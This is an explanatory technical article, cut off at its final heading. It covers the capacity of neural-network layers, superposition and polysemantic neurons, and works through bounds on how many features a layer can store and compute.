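# Capacity limits of neural networks and why neurons respond to unrelated features

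## Neurons, features and the meanings of capacity

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers entering its layer, then applies a nonlinear function that is the same for every neuron in the layer. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width, D. Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a numerical score of the network's mistakes, without anyone specifying what each neuron should respond to.

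Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks, often begin by collecting the inputs that most excite a neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one orientation, and others that respond to dog heads. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not responding to a hidden resemblance between cats and cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, as this one does, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

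Mixed neurons make a network hard to read because each connection between them combines many pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time. They also describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects only cars, by looking for windows above wheels, and show that the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

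Clean neurons seem to be rarer in language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older language model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, or under 2%. That figure also depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons, and some neurons may follow no describable pattern.

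The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. The idea that a concept can be spread over many units is older; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Hinton and others in 1986. Testing whether a shortage of capacity explains polysemantic neurons requires knowing how much capacity the network has, which depends on what one counts.

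### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". This definition is good enough for most purposes but hard to make precise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three possible definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical pattern that a protein model has found and chemists have not. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead require that a feature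 not break down into simpler independent factors.

The difficulty goes away in toy models, where the experimenter creates the data. Each coordinate of the input vector is one feature by construction, so if the coordinates vary independently, a neuron that combines two of them is unambiguously polysemantic. Much of the theory therefore uses toy models.

Most of the theory also assumes that features correspond to directions. Suppose there are N features with values x₁, …, x_N. The layer assigns each feature i a direction wᵢ, a list of D numbers, and the vector of activations is the sum

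h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N.

A feature may be a complicated function of the pixels or words. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a good deal of experimental support in language models, but no one has shown that it covers everything these models represent.

Features are sparse if each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Here p is the probability that a feature is active, and s is the number of features active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the regime where s is much smaller than D, D is much smaller than N, and N is much smaller than the number of possible combinations of active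 features. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 features and at most three active at once, there are about 167 million.

### Why look at neurons at all

If features are directions, then for some representations there is no reason to inspect the particular directions that happen to be neurons. This is true of representations that go straight into further weighted sums, like the word embeddings at the start of a language model. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix, and the next weights by its inverse, changes what every coordinate means but leaves the network's computation the same.

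A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. Applying a ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes on which the ReLU acts are special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

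Recent evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets the language model Llama 3.1 8B still make a verb agree with its subject when every other unit is held at its average value. The set was about 100 times smaller for units taken just after the nonlinearity than for coordinates taken one linear map later. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms. They needed about the same number of units with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

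*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on this by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. Both papers suggest that neurons are more useful units than many researchers had assumed. Neither finding requires the neurons to be monosemantic, since a neuron among the 200 that handle verb agreement could have other functions on other sentences.

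### Rotation and overlap

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) use two diagrams to show how a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. The horizontal and vertical axes each represent a neuron, and each arrow represents a feature.

The first picture shows two features whose arrows, w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), are at right angles to each other and at 45° to the axes. The first neuron receives 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the second receives 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so both neurons respond to both features. Even so, the space has enough dimensions for both features, and no information is lost. Projecting the vector onto w₁ returns x₁ exactly, whatever x₂ is, and rotating the arrows by 45° would give each feature its own neuron.

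In the second picture there are more arrows than axes. Three arrows of length 1 can spread out to angles of 120°, for instance w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), but they cannot all be at right angles. No rotation helps now, because a rotation leaves the angles between arrows as they were. Projecting onto w₁ gives x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and the last two terms are interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap its own. In general, the projection of h onto wᵢ is

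|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ,

where the first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the drawback with colours, using the three arrows to represent amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue then lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. A decoder given only the point cannot recover the original colour. But if the colours are sparse, with at most two of the three primaries present at once, salmon cannot occur, and a decoder can recover the colour because each point comes from only one.

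The second picture is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-part definition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also adopts. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps that of at least one other, and if a single decoder can recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. The measure of accuracy is R², the fraction of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second condition matters because it is easy to fit many directions into a plane, but doing so is useful only if the features' values can be recovered.

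Elhage and colleagues had used a simpler test, which in effect checks whether the feature directions are linearly dependent. Taken literally, that test also counts a layer that stores one feature cleanly and drops another, because any set containing a direction of length zero is linearly dependent. The two-part definition excludes such a layer. It does allow two features to overlap in a space with room for both, but the case that matters for capacity is N larger than D.

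A polysemantic neuron is therefore not in itself evidence of a shortage. The post on neuron polysemanticity gives an example of the first picture in a trained network. A small network learns to multiply two numbers, x and y, which it can conveniently do by squaring x + y and x − y and subtracting, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The neurons look mixed because they respond to both inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions. Arguably, x + y and x − y are the real features here, which brings back the problem of defining a feature. Bereska and Gavves list rotation, superposition and noise during training among the explanations of polysemantic neurons, and chance in the starting weights can also mix neurons. The post still presents superposition as a likely cause of a substantial part of the mixing in real networks, but acknowledges that it has no clear real-world case of the alternative.

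Interference can also help. The sum in the formula above acts as noise if the features are unrelated. But Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in passages of text, and found related words whose directions reinforce each other. "December" in a passage helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words tend to appear together. Most of the theory leaves this out because it assumes independent features.

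### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out exactly the smallest case of superposition, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other, so there are four possible inputs. The layer stores one number, h = x₁ − x₂, so the first feature has direction +1 and the second −1. The readout estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

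| Active features | Probability | h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are on and cancel, so the expected total error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as off instead gives an error of 1 whenever the second is on, or p on average. Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p, which means p is below 1/2. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. For p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of fifty.

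The original threshold still holds if both codes may use a constant offset: the shared code has the lower error for every p below 1/2. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a decoder that has lost the second feature does better to guess its average, p, than to guess zero. Its error is then p(1 − p), and the simple readout above beats it only for p below 1/3. But the shared code can use an offset too. When h = 0, it can report q for both features, where q is the probability that both are on given that h is 0. A ReLU with a suitable slope and offset does exactly this as long as p is below 1/2. At p = 0.4, this lowers the shared code's total error from 0.32 to about 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the code that keeps one feature.

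The ReLU is essential. A readout that can only scale h and add a constant explains at most half the variance of x₁, however rare the features are. The best such estimate is p + h/2, and the fraction of variance it explains is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. Their covariance and the variance of x₁ are both p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is 1/2. The simple ReLU readout reaches R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

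The linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained. The total error is p(1 − p), the same as from keeping one feature and guessing the average of the other, so with a linear readout, sharing gains nothing over dropping a feature. Researchers who test whether a network represents something by fitting a linear map to its activations can therefore get a mediocre score for a feature that a ReLU would recover almost perfectly.

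### What "capacity" can mean

People use "capacity" to mean several different quantities, so seemingly contradictory claims about how much a layer holds are often about different quantities. Shi and colleagues list seven, which fall into five groups. The two-feature example has just enough detail to distinguish these groups.

| Meaning | What it depends on | In the two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
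| Number of directions | How much overlap one tolerates | 2 in one dimension |
| Share of a dimension per feature | The lengths and overlaps of the directions | 1/2 each |
| Number of recoverable features | The readout, the sparsity and the permitted error | 2 with a ReLU and small p; 0 with a linear readout that must explain more than half the variance |
| Number of computable functions | Width, depth, number of weights and the functions wanted | "Exactly one is on", but not "both are on" |
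| Bits | The precision of the activations | At most log₂ 3, about 1.6 |

The number of directions is the easiest measure of capacity to count but the least informative, because even a plane can hold any number of them. Width only sets a minimum for how much they overlap. For N unit-length directions in D dimensions, the Welch bound says the largest overlap between any two is at least √((N − D)/(D(N − 1))). For three directions in two dimensions, this gives 1/2, which directions 120° apart attain exactly.

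Scherlis and colleagues use the term "feature capacity" for the share of a dimension that a feature receives. It ranges from 0 for an ignored feature to 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps no other, and the capacities in a layer add up to at most D, the layer's number of dimensions. Feature capacity describes how a layer divides its space, but does not by itself determine how large the network's errors will be.

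Whether features can be recovered from the activations depends heavily on the decoder. If one linear map must recover every combination of s active features, the width has to grow nearly as s². If the decoder instead searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, a width proportional to s, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough, given suitable feature directions. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder and see no contradiction between the two results.

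Recovering features is also different from computing with them. From h = x₁ − x₂, a network can compute whether exactly one feature is on, as ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h). It cannot compute whether both are on, because h is the same when both are on as when neither is. This holds even at p = 0.01, where the readout explains 99% of the variance of each feature. Both features are on so rarely that missing this case hardly affects the average error, but it is the only case the "both" function has to detect. Shi and colleagues cite larger-scale results by Adler and Shavit, in which N on-off features fit into on the order of log N dimensions, while a network of width D can compute at most on the order of D²/log D features, for particular families of functions and under assumptions about depth and weights.

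Capacity can also be measured in bits, but this gives a finite limit only if precision is limited. A single real number can hold arbitrarily many on-off features as its binary digits, though no ReLU could read them out in one step. If each activation lies between −R and R and differences smaller than δ are lost, a layer can carry at most D log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. The log₂ 3 in the example arises because the stored number takes three values. Capacity can also be counted in bits per parameter, which measures how much the weights retain from training rather than how much the activations carry on one input.

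### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical bounds cover every arrangement that meets their assumptions, but they don't show whether training finds a good one. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many on-off features can be active before a ReLU readout may misidentify them. Solvable models, like the network of squaring neurons in Scherlis and colleagues, are simple enough that researchers can calculate the lowest loss by hand and see how it depends on sparsity. Small trained models, such as those of Elhage and colleagues, show what training reaches when the experimenter has chosen the features and can check each one. The puzzling neurons were found in large networks, where researchers have to estimate the features before they can count them.

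## How many features a layer can store

A layer of width D can hold only D directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more if the directions may overlap a little, and superposition depends on this extra capacity.

### Packing directions

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their inner product, or the cosine of the angle between them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 shows that any N points, in any number of dimensions, can be mapped into a space with on the order of log N/μ² dimensions without changing any distance between them by more than a fraction μ. Applying the lemma to N perpendicular directions gives N directions that are still almost perpendicular, so the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

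Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof of this using random directions, with each of a direction's D coordinates set to +1/√D or −1/√D by a coin flip. The overlap of two such directions is the average of D independent values of +1 or −1, and its typical size is 1/√D. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that the overlap exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−Dμ²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below N²e^(−Dμ²/2). If that number is at most 1, which is true for N up to e^(Dμ²/4), some set of N directions must keep every overlap within μ.

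In 1,000 dimensions, this comes to about 22,000 directions with no overlap above 0.2, and in 2,000 dimensions, about 485 million. But if the overlap limit is 0.1, the formula guarantees only 12 directions in 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly perpendicular. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with Dμ², so a layer benefits only if it is wide enough for the overlap it can tolerate.

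Random directions are also nearly optimal. Garg and colleagues use a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that N directions with overlaps below μ need at least on the order of log N/(μ² log(1/μ)) dimensions, for μ between 1/√N and 1/2.

### The overlap that remains

Some overlap is unavoidable once N exceeds D, and Shi and colleagues set out a short calculation of the minimum. The overlaps form an N × N matrix, with wᵢ · wⱼ in row i and column j. Each direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to N. This total is also the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, at most D of which are nonzero because the directions lie in D dimensions.

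The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When D numbers have a fixed sum N, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal to N/D, which gives D × (N/D)² = N²/D. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves the total squared overlap between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ N²/D − N = N(N − D)/D.

There are N(N − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the average squared overlap is at least (N − D)/(D(N − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so taking the square root gives the Welch bound from the previous section, √((N − D)/(D(N − 1))).

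For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total squared overlap is at least 90,000 and the average is at least 0.0009, so at least one pair overlaps by 0.03 or more. This minimum hardly depends on the number of features. It is 0.022 for 2,000 features and never exceeds 1/√D, or 0.032, for any number of features. The number of overlaps does grow as features are added. The squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least N/D − 1 on average, which is 1 for 2,000 features and 9 for 10,000.

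An arrangement reaches the minimum total exactly when it is a tight frame, meaning that its directions cover every part of the space equally. Three directions at 120° in a plane do this, and so do five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. An arrangement with the minimum total can still contain pairs that overlap badly. In the pentagon, the overlaps are 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two corners apart, while the Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61.

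The same minimum applies if the network reads each feature along a separate readout direction vᵢ instead of along wᵢ. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove this under the condition that vᵢ · wᵢ = 1, so that a feature of strength 1 contributes 1 to its own reading. Without this condition, shorter readout directions could reduce the interference simply by shrinking it along with the signal. In their example, three feature directions are 120° apart, and the readouts shrink the signals to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest interference is then 1/20, apparently far below the Welch bound of 1/2. When the readouts are rescaled to restore each signal to full strength, the largest interference is exactly 1/2.

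### From overlaps to interference

An overlap of 0.03 causes little interference when only one feature is active. When s features are active, their contributions to the reading of any other feature add up. If the directions are random, each overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/D, so s features of strength 1 produce interference with a variance of about s/D and a typical size of √(s/D). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) gives the same order of magnitude and derives the exact distribution of the readings for Gaussian directions.

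In a layer of width 1,000, the typical interference is 0.1 with 10 active features and 0.32 with 100. With 250 it reaches 0.5, and many inactive features look active. If the network has to read every feature correctly, the problem starts with fewer active features, because among 10,000 features the largest random error is about four times the typical one.

These figures assume that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. For an unlucky set of active features, the overlaps all have the same sign, and s overlaps of typical size add up to s/√D. With 100 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 3.2 instead of 0.32. Much of the apparent disagreement between the bounds below arises because the total grows with √s when the overlaps partly cancel and with s when they all have the same sign.

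Even directions that are as far apart as possible can fail in this way. Take the three directions at 120° again, with nonnegative feature values. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readout is exact at any strength. The same holds when only the second or third feature is active.

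Suppose the true values are (1, 0.4, 0). The projections are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU returns (0.8, 0, 0), which understates the first feature and misses the second. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, as they are when nothing is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout can distinguish these two cases.

### One linear map for every input

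Elhage and colleagues argued that a linear representation makes features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select a feature's direction and respond to it in a single step. Garg and colleagues treat linear representation and linear access as separate claims and calculate what linear access requires. They look for feature directions and readout directions vᵢ such that vᵢ · h is within ε of the feature value xᵢ for every feature i, on every input with at most s active features and values between −1 and 1. They may choose both sets of directions, but must use the same ones for every input.

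If every overlap is below ε/s and the network reads each feature along its own direction, s active features produce interference of at most ε. Setting μ = ε/s in the packing formula gives a sufficient width of order s² log N/ε².

Their harder result is that no other choice of directions does much better. For a fixed ε, the width must be at least of order (s²/log s) · log(N/s). The proof requires ε to be larger than √5 · s^(3/2)/√N, so N must be large compared with s³. Shi and colleagues restate the result for ε below 1/2 and s at most of order log N.

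The proof assumes that the layer is narrower than this and constructs an input on which the readout fails. The table of products vᵢ · wⱼ has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most D. Because the rank is so low, Alon's theorem implies that every group of about N/(4s) features contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's reading by more than ε/s. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there are then enough such pairs that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2s others. At least s of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates just s of them produces an error larger than ε.

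The theorem has to allow readout directions that differ from the feature directions, because such readouts can recover features more accurately. In a plane, for instance, the feature directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, but the readouts v₁ = (1, −0.75) and v₂ = (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly because each readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

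Garg and colleagues show that a linear map can read many more features than there are dimensions, even when the feature directions are nearly parallel. Adding one shared vector to every feature direction, and another to every readout direction, makes the features nearly parallel without changing the order of the required width. Large overlaps between feature directions therefore do not by themselves mean that a linear readout will fail. However, this construction requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout must point almost the same way as its feature, and different features must be almost perpendicular.

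Adding a ReLU does not lower the order of the required width, at least for features that are either on or off and for s below √N. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output is positive exactly when a feature is on, the weighted sum going into it must already be higher whenever the feature is on than when it is off. A threshold on the weighted sum would therefore also detect the feature, and Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound on width applies to thresholds.

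The previous section's ReLU readout of two features in one dimension is consistent with this because it does not work for every input. It fails when both features are on.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar limit for a ReLU readout that identifies which on-off features are active. With Gaussian random directions, the readout succeeds on every input with up to about √(D/log N) active features, where D is the layer's width and N is the number of features, so s active features require a width of about s² log N. With directions that all overlap equally and attain the Welch bound, the limit rises to about √D active features, and the required width falls to about s².

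### When most inputs are enough

The unlucky combinations of features that force the width up to s² may never occur in a network. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses a weaker requirement. It fixes a set of s active features, draws all N directions at random, and bounds the probability that any feature's reading is off by more than ε.

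For one feature, this chance is at most 2e^(−Dε²/(2s)), because the interference behaves much like a Gaussian variable with variance s/D. Adding up the chances for all N features gives at most 2Ne^(−Dε²/(2s)). The probability of any error is therefore no more than η if

D ≥ (2s/ε²) · ln(2N/η).

The width now grows in proportion to s, even though the readout is the same linear map as before. The calculation has to allow for any of the N features being misread, but not for every possible set of active features. Errors are more likely among the inactive features, partly because there are so many of them and partly because each receives interference from all s active features, while an active feature receives it from only the other s − 1.

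Vompa compared a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate with simulations, using 40,000 trials for each combination of width, number of features and number of active features. The simulations covered widths from 64 to 512 and up to 4,096 features. The observed rates approached the estimate as failures became rare.

This is weaker than a guarantee about a given network, because the probability covers the random choice of directions as well as the input, and a trained network has one set of directions that was not drawn at random. The result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for random inputs partly closes this gap. It applies to any given set of directions that has small overlaps and is nearly a tight frame, and it assumes that each feature is active independently with the same probability. The ReLU readout then identifies the active features with high probability as long as their average number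 is at most on the order of D/log N. Measurements are needed to determine whether the directions in a language model meet these conditions, and Vompa describes the connection with language models as speculative.

### Searching for a sparse explanation

A different kind of readout can work for every input without a width of s². Compressed sensing, which grew out of papers by Candès, Romberg and Tao and by Donoho in 2006, recovers a sparse list of N numbers from D weighted sums of them. One of its methods, basis pursuit, finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, a width of order s · log(N/s) is enough to exactly recover every list with at most s nonzero entries.

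The three directions at 120° show how a search can do better than a projection. Adding the same amount to all three features does not change the activations, because the three directions sum to zero. If the true values are (1, 0.4, 0), every list of the form (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t) produces the same activations. When values cannot be negative, the list with the smallest sum has t = 0, which gives the true values. The ReLU readout had lost the second feature, even though the activations contained the information needed to recover it.

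A search cannot identify the input if two permitted inputs produce the same activations. For example, when all three features are equally active, the search wrongly returns zero for each. To rule out such collisions, compressed sensing requires the map from features to activations to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector of feature values. This condition is called the restricted isometry property, and wide enough random maps satisfy it with high probability.

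However, the search needs repeated calculation, so neither a single layer of weights and ReLUs nor the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder can perform it in one step. Vompa cites work showing that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can carry out iterative methods of this kind. Transformers could therefore store features more densely than a one-step readout can recover, but how far they do so is unknown.

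Vompa also tried adding iterative steps to sparse autoencoders. The explained variance rose from 70% to about 76% on activations from the image model CLIP and stayed at 99.9% on those from the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing Qwen's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.10 with a one-step encoder, 0.13 with sixteen steps of one iterative method, and 0.04 with thirty-two steps of another. In this test, the choice of method mattered more than whether it was iterative.

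### Why the bounds agree

The table gives the widths for a million features, calculated from the formulas in the proofs. For the two linear readouts, the permitted chance of failure η is 1% and the permitted error is 1/2, which lets a threshold separate on from off. The constant C depends on how the directions are chosen.

| Readout | What it must get right | Width that suffices | s = 10 | s = 20 |
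|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, along each feature's own direction | Every input with s active features | (2s²/ε²) · ln(N²/η) | 25,800 | 103,000 |
| Linear, along each feature's own direction | A fixed set of s active features, with random directions | (2s/ε²) · ln(2N/η) | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Basis pursuit | Every input with s active features, exactly | C · s · ln(N/s) | 115 C | 216 C |

In the top row, η is the chance of drawing a bad set of directions, and a good set works on every input. In the middle row, η also includes the chance of drawing a bad input. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues shows that no linear readout with a width proportional to s can work on every input. The bound does not apply to a readout that may fail on some inputs, or to one that adapts its calculation to each input, so the three results are compatible.

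These widths are sufficient, but better constructions may need fewer neurons. They still show how large a layer has to be before the exponential growth is useful. With 10,000 features instead of a million, the formula in the top row gives 18,400 neurons for s = 10, which is 8,400 more than the network would need to give every feature its own neuron.

Another apparent conflict comes from measuring error in different ways. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, the best linear readout has a total squared error of at least N − D times the variance of one feature, however sparse the features are. A layer that stored D features perfectly and dropped the others would achieve this minimum. The result therefore seems to rule out a linear readout of more than D features.

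Suppose 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions in a tight frame. Each feature is active with probability p = 0.001, so about ten are active at a time, with values of +1 or −1. Reading a feature along its own direction gives an average interference variance of p(N/D − 1) = 0.009, or a typical error of about 0.095. This error is small compared with an active value of ±1, so a threshold will usually separate active features from inactive ones. But the squared error is nine times the variance of the feature itself, which is only 0.001 because the feature is nearly always zero. The readout therefore has an R² of −8, far worse than always guessing zero.

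The same readout can therefore be good at detecting features and very bad at explaining their variance. Most of the squared error comes from small false readings on inactive features. A ReLU with a negative offset removes many of these, but it also reduces the readings of active features.

### The limit set by precision

The bounds so far treat activations as exact real numbers. If activations instead range from −R to R with a resolution of δ, each coordinate has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, so D coordinates have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^D combinations. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the limit from the previous section, D · log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

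With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each coordinate carries about 7.65 bits, so 1,000 coordinates carry about 7,650. Specifying which 10 of a million features are on takes about 178 bits, and 7,650 bits could distinguish every set of around 630 active features. At the same width, the formula in the middle row of the table covers only six, so in this example the readout limits the layer far more than precision does. The precision limit is an upper bound, and a layer that stores features as a sum of directions may be unable to reach it.

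Counting bits also helps explain the form of the compressed sensing result. Specifying which s of N features are active takes on the order of s · log(N/s) bits. If each coordinate carries a fixed number of bits, the width must grow at least that fast for any encoding and any decoder. The width that basis pursuit needs is therefore within a constant factor of this lower bound.

### What training chooses

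The bounds don't determine which arrangement training reaches, partly because they treat all features as equally important, whereas minimizing a loss function may give some features more space than others and drop the rest. The bounds also apply only to storage, and computing new features from the stored ones requires more width.

A trained layer's interference can be close to the theoretical minimum even if training has not discovered an efficient geometry. Borobia and colleagues measured the average squared interference in seven sets of random directions, which encode nothing, using the best linear readout for each. All seven were within 0.05% of the minimum, so closeness to it is not the sign of an efficient geometry that researchers had sometimes taken it to be. Borobia and colleagues also prove that, with the best linear readout, the distance from the minimum depends only on how unevenly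 the features share the space.

They also trained 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons, varying the loss, the width, the number of features and the sparsity. Networks trained with an L² loss, which squares each error, ended with 19 to 32 times the minimum interference. With an L⁴ loss, which raises errors to the fourth power and so penalizes large ones more heavily, the interference was 0.02% above the minimum. The theoretical minimum does not depend on the loss, so no one could have predicted this difference from it. All the networks learned one family of tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

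## How many features a layer can compute

Storing features only preserves values that earlier layers computed. To compute new features, a layer also needs weights that determine which inputs each new feature depends on, and the storage bounds don't account for those weights.

The standard test case is the AND of two on-off features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron computes it exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). N inputs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 inputs have 499,500 possible ANDs. If a network had a separate neuron for each AND, nearly all of those neurons would output 0 on any sparse input. Below, N′ is the number of ANDs the layer must compute.

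### Counting the functions

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound by counting. They consider a fixed architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, depending on its weights. Each function needs its own setting of the weights, so a family of 2^k functions needs 2^k settings. There are too few short bit strings to give each setting a different one, so most of the functions need about k bits to describe their weights.

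Each function in the family computes the ANDs of the same N′ pairs of inputs but outputs them in a different order. There are N′! possible orders, so the weights must hold log₂(N′!) bits, or roughly N′ log₂ N′ − 1.44 N′. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs 2.3 million weights, and a single square matrix with that many weights is about 1,520 wide.

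In general, computing N′ outputs takes on the order of N′ log N′ parameters if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. A network with a fixed number of D × D matrices has on the order of D² parameters, so its width must be at least of order √(N′ log N′). Equivalently, a layer of width D can compute at most on the order of D²/log D features. A layer of 1,000 neurons with one matrix of 8-bit weights can compute at most about 460,000 ordered ANDs.

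Storing features takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. By the packing formula for linear readouts, about 260 dimensions can store a million on-off features if only one is active at a time. Storing a trillion features takes about 480 dimensions, but computing a trillion ordered ANDs with one matrix of 8-bit weights takes a width of about 2.2 million.

The bound also covers networks that make mistakes. Most inputs with two active features may not switch on any AND in the list, in which case a network that always answered zero would nearly always be right. Adler and Shavit therefore measure errors on N′ test inputs that each switch on exactly one AND in the list. They keep only orderings that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs, where ε is the permitted error rate. A network with that error rate still matches the intended ordering better than any other,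 much as an error-correcting code can recover a message with a few wrong symbols. For a million ANDs and a 10% error rate, the bound falls from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

Many of the bits the weights must store encode the order of the outputs. If any order will do, the weights only have to encode which pairs are in the list. Choosing a million of the 50 million pairs of 10,000 inputs takes at least 5.6 million bits, and the number falls to zero if the list contains every pair. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the limits for tasks in which order doesn't matter.

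The bound limits what one architecture can do across a whole family of functions, and a particular function may need far fewer bits. Shi and colleagues point out that converting bits to width also assumes a fixed depth and precision. Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of weights without widening the network.

Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. If training on every substantially different shuffling of a text of r words produced a different function, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't try to prove this premise, and it cannot hold for very large texts. A trillion words would require more than 30 trillion bits, but a trillion 16-bit weights hold only 16 trillion.

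### A construction close to the limit

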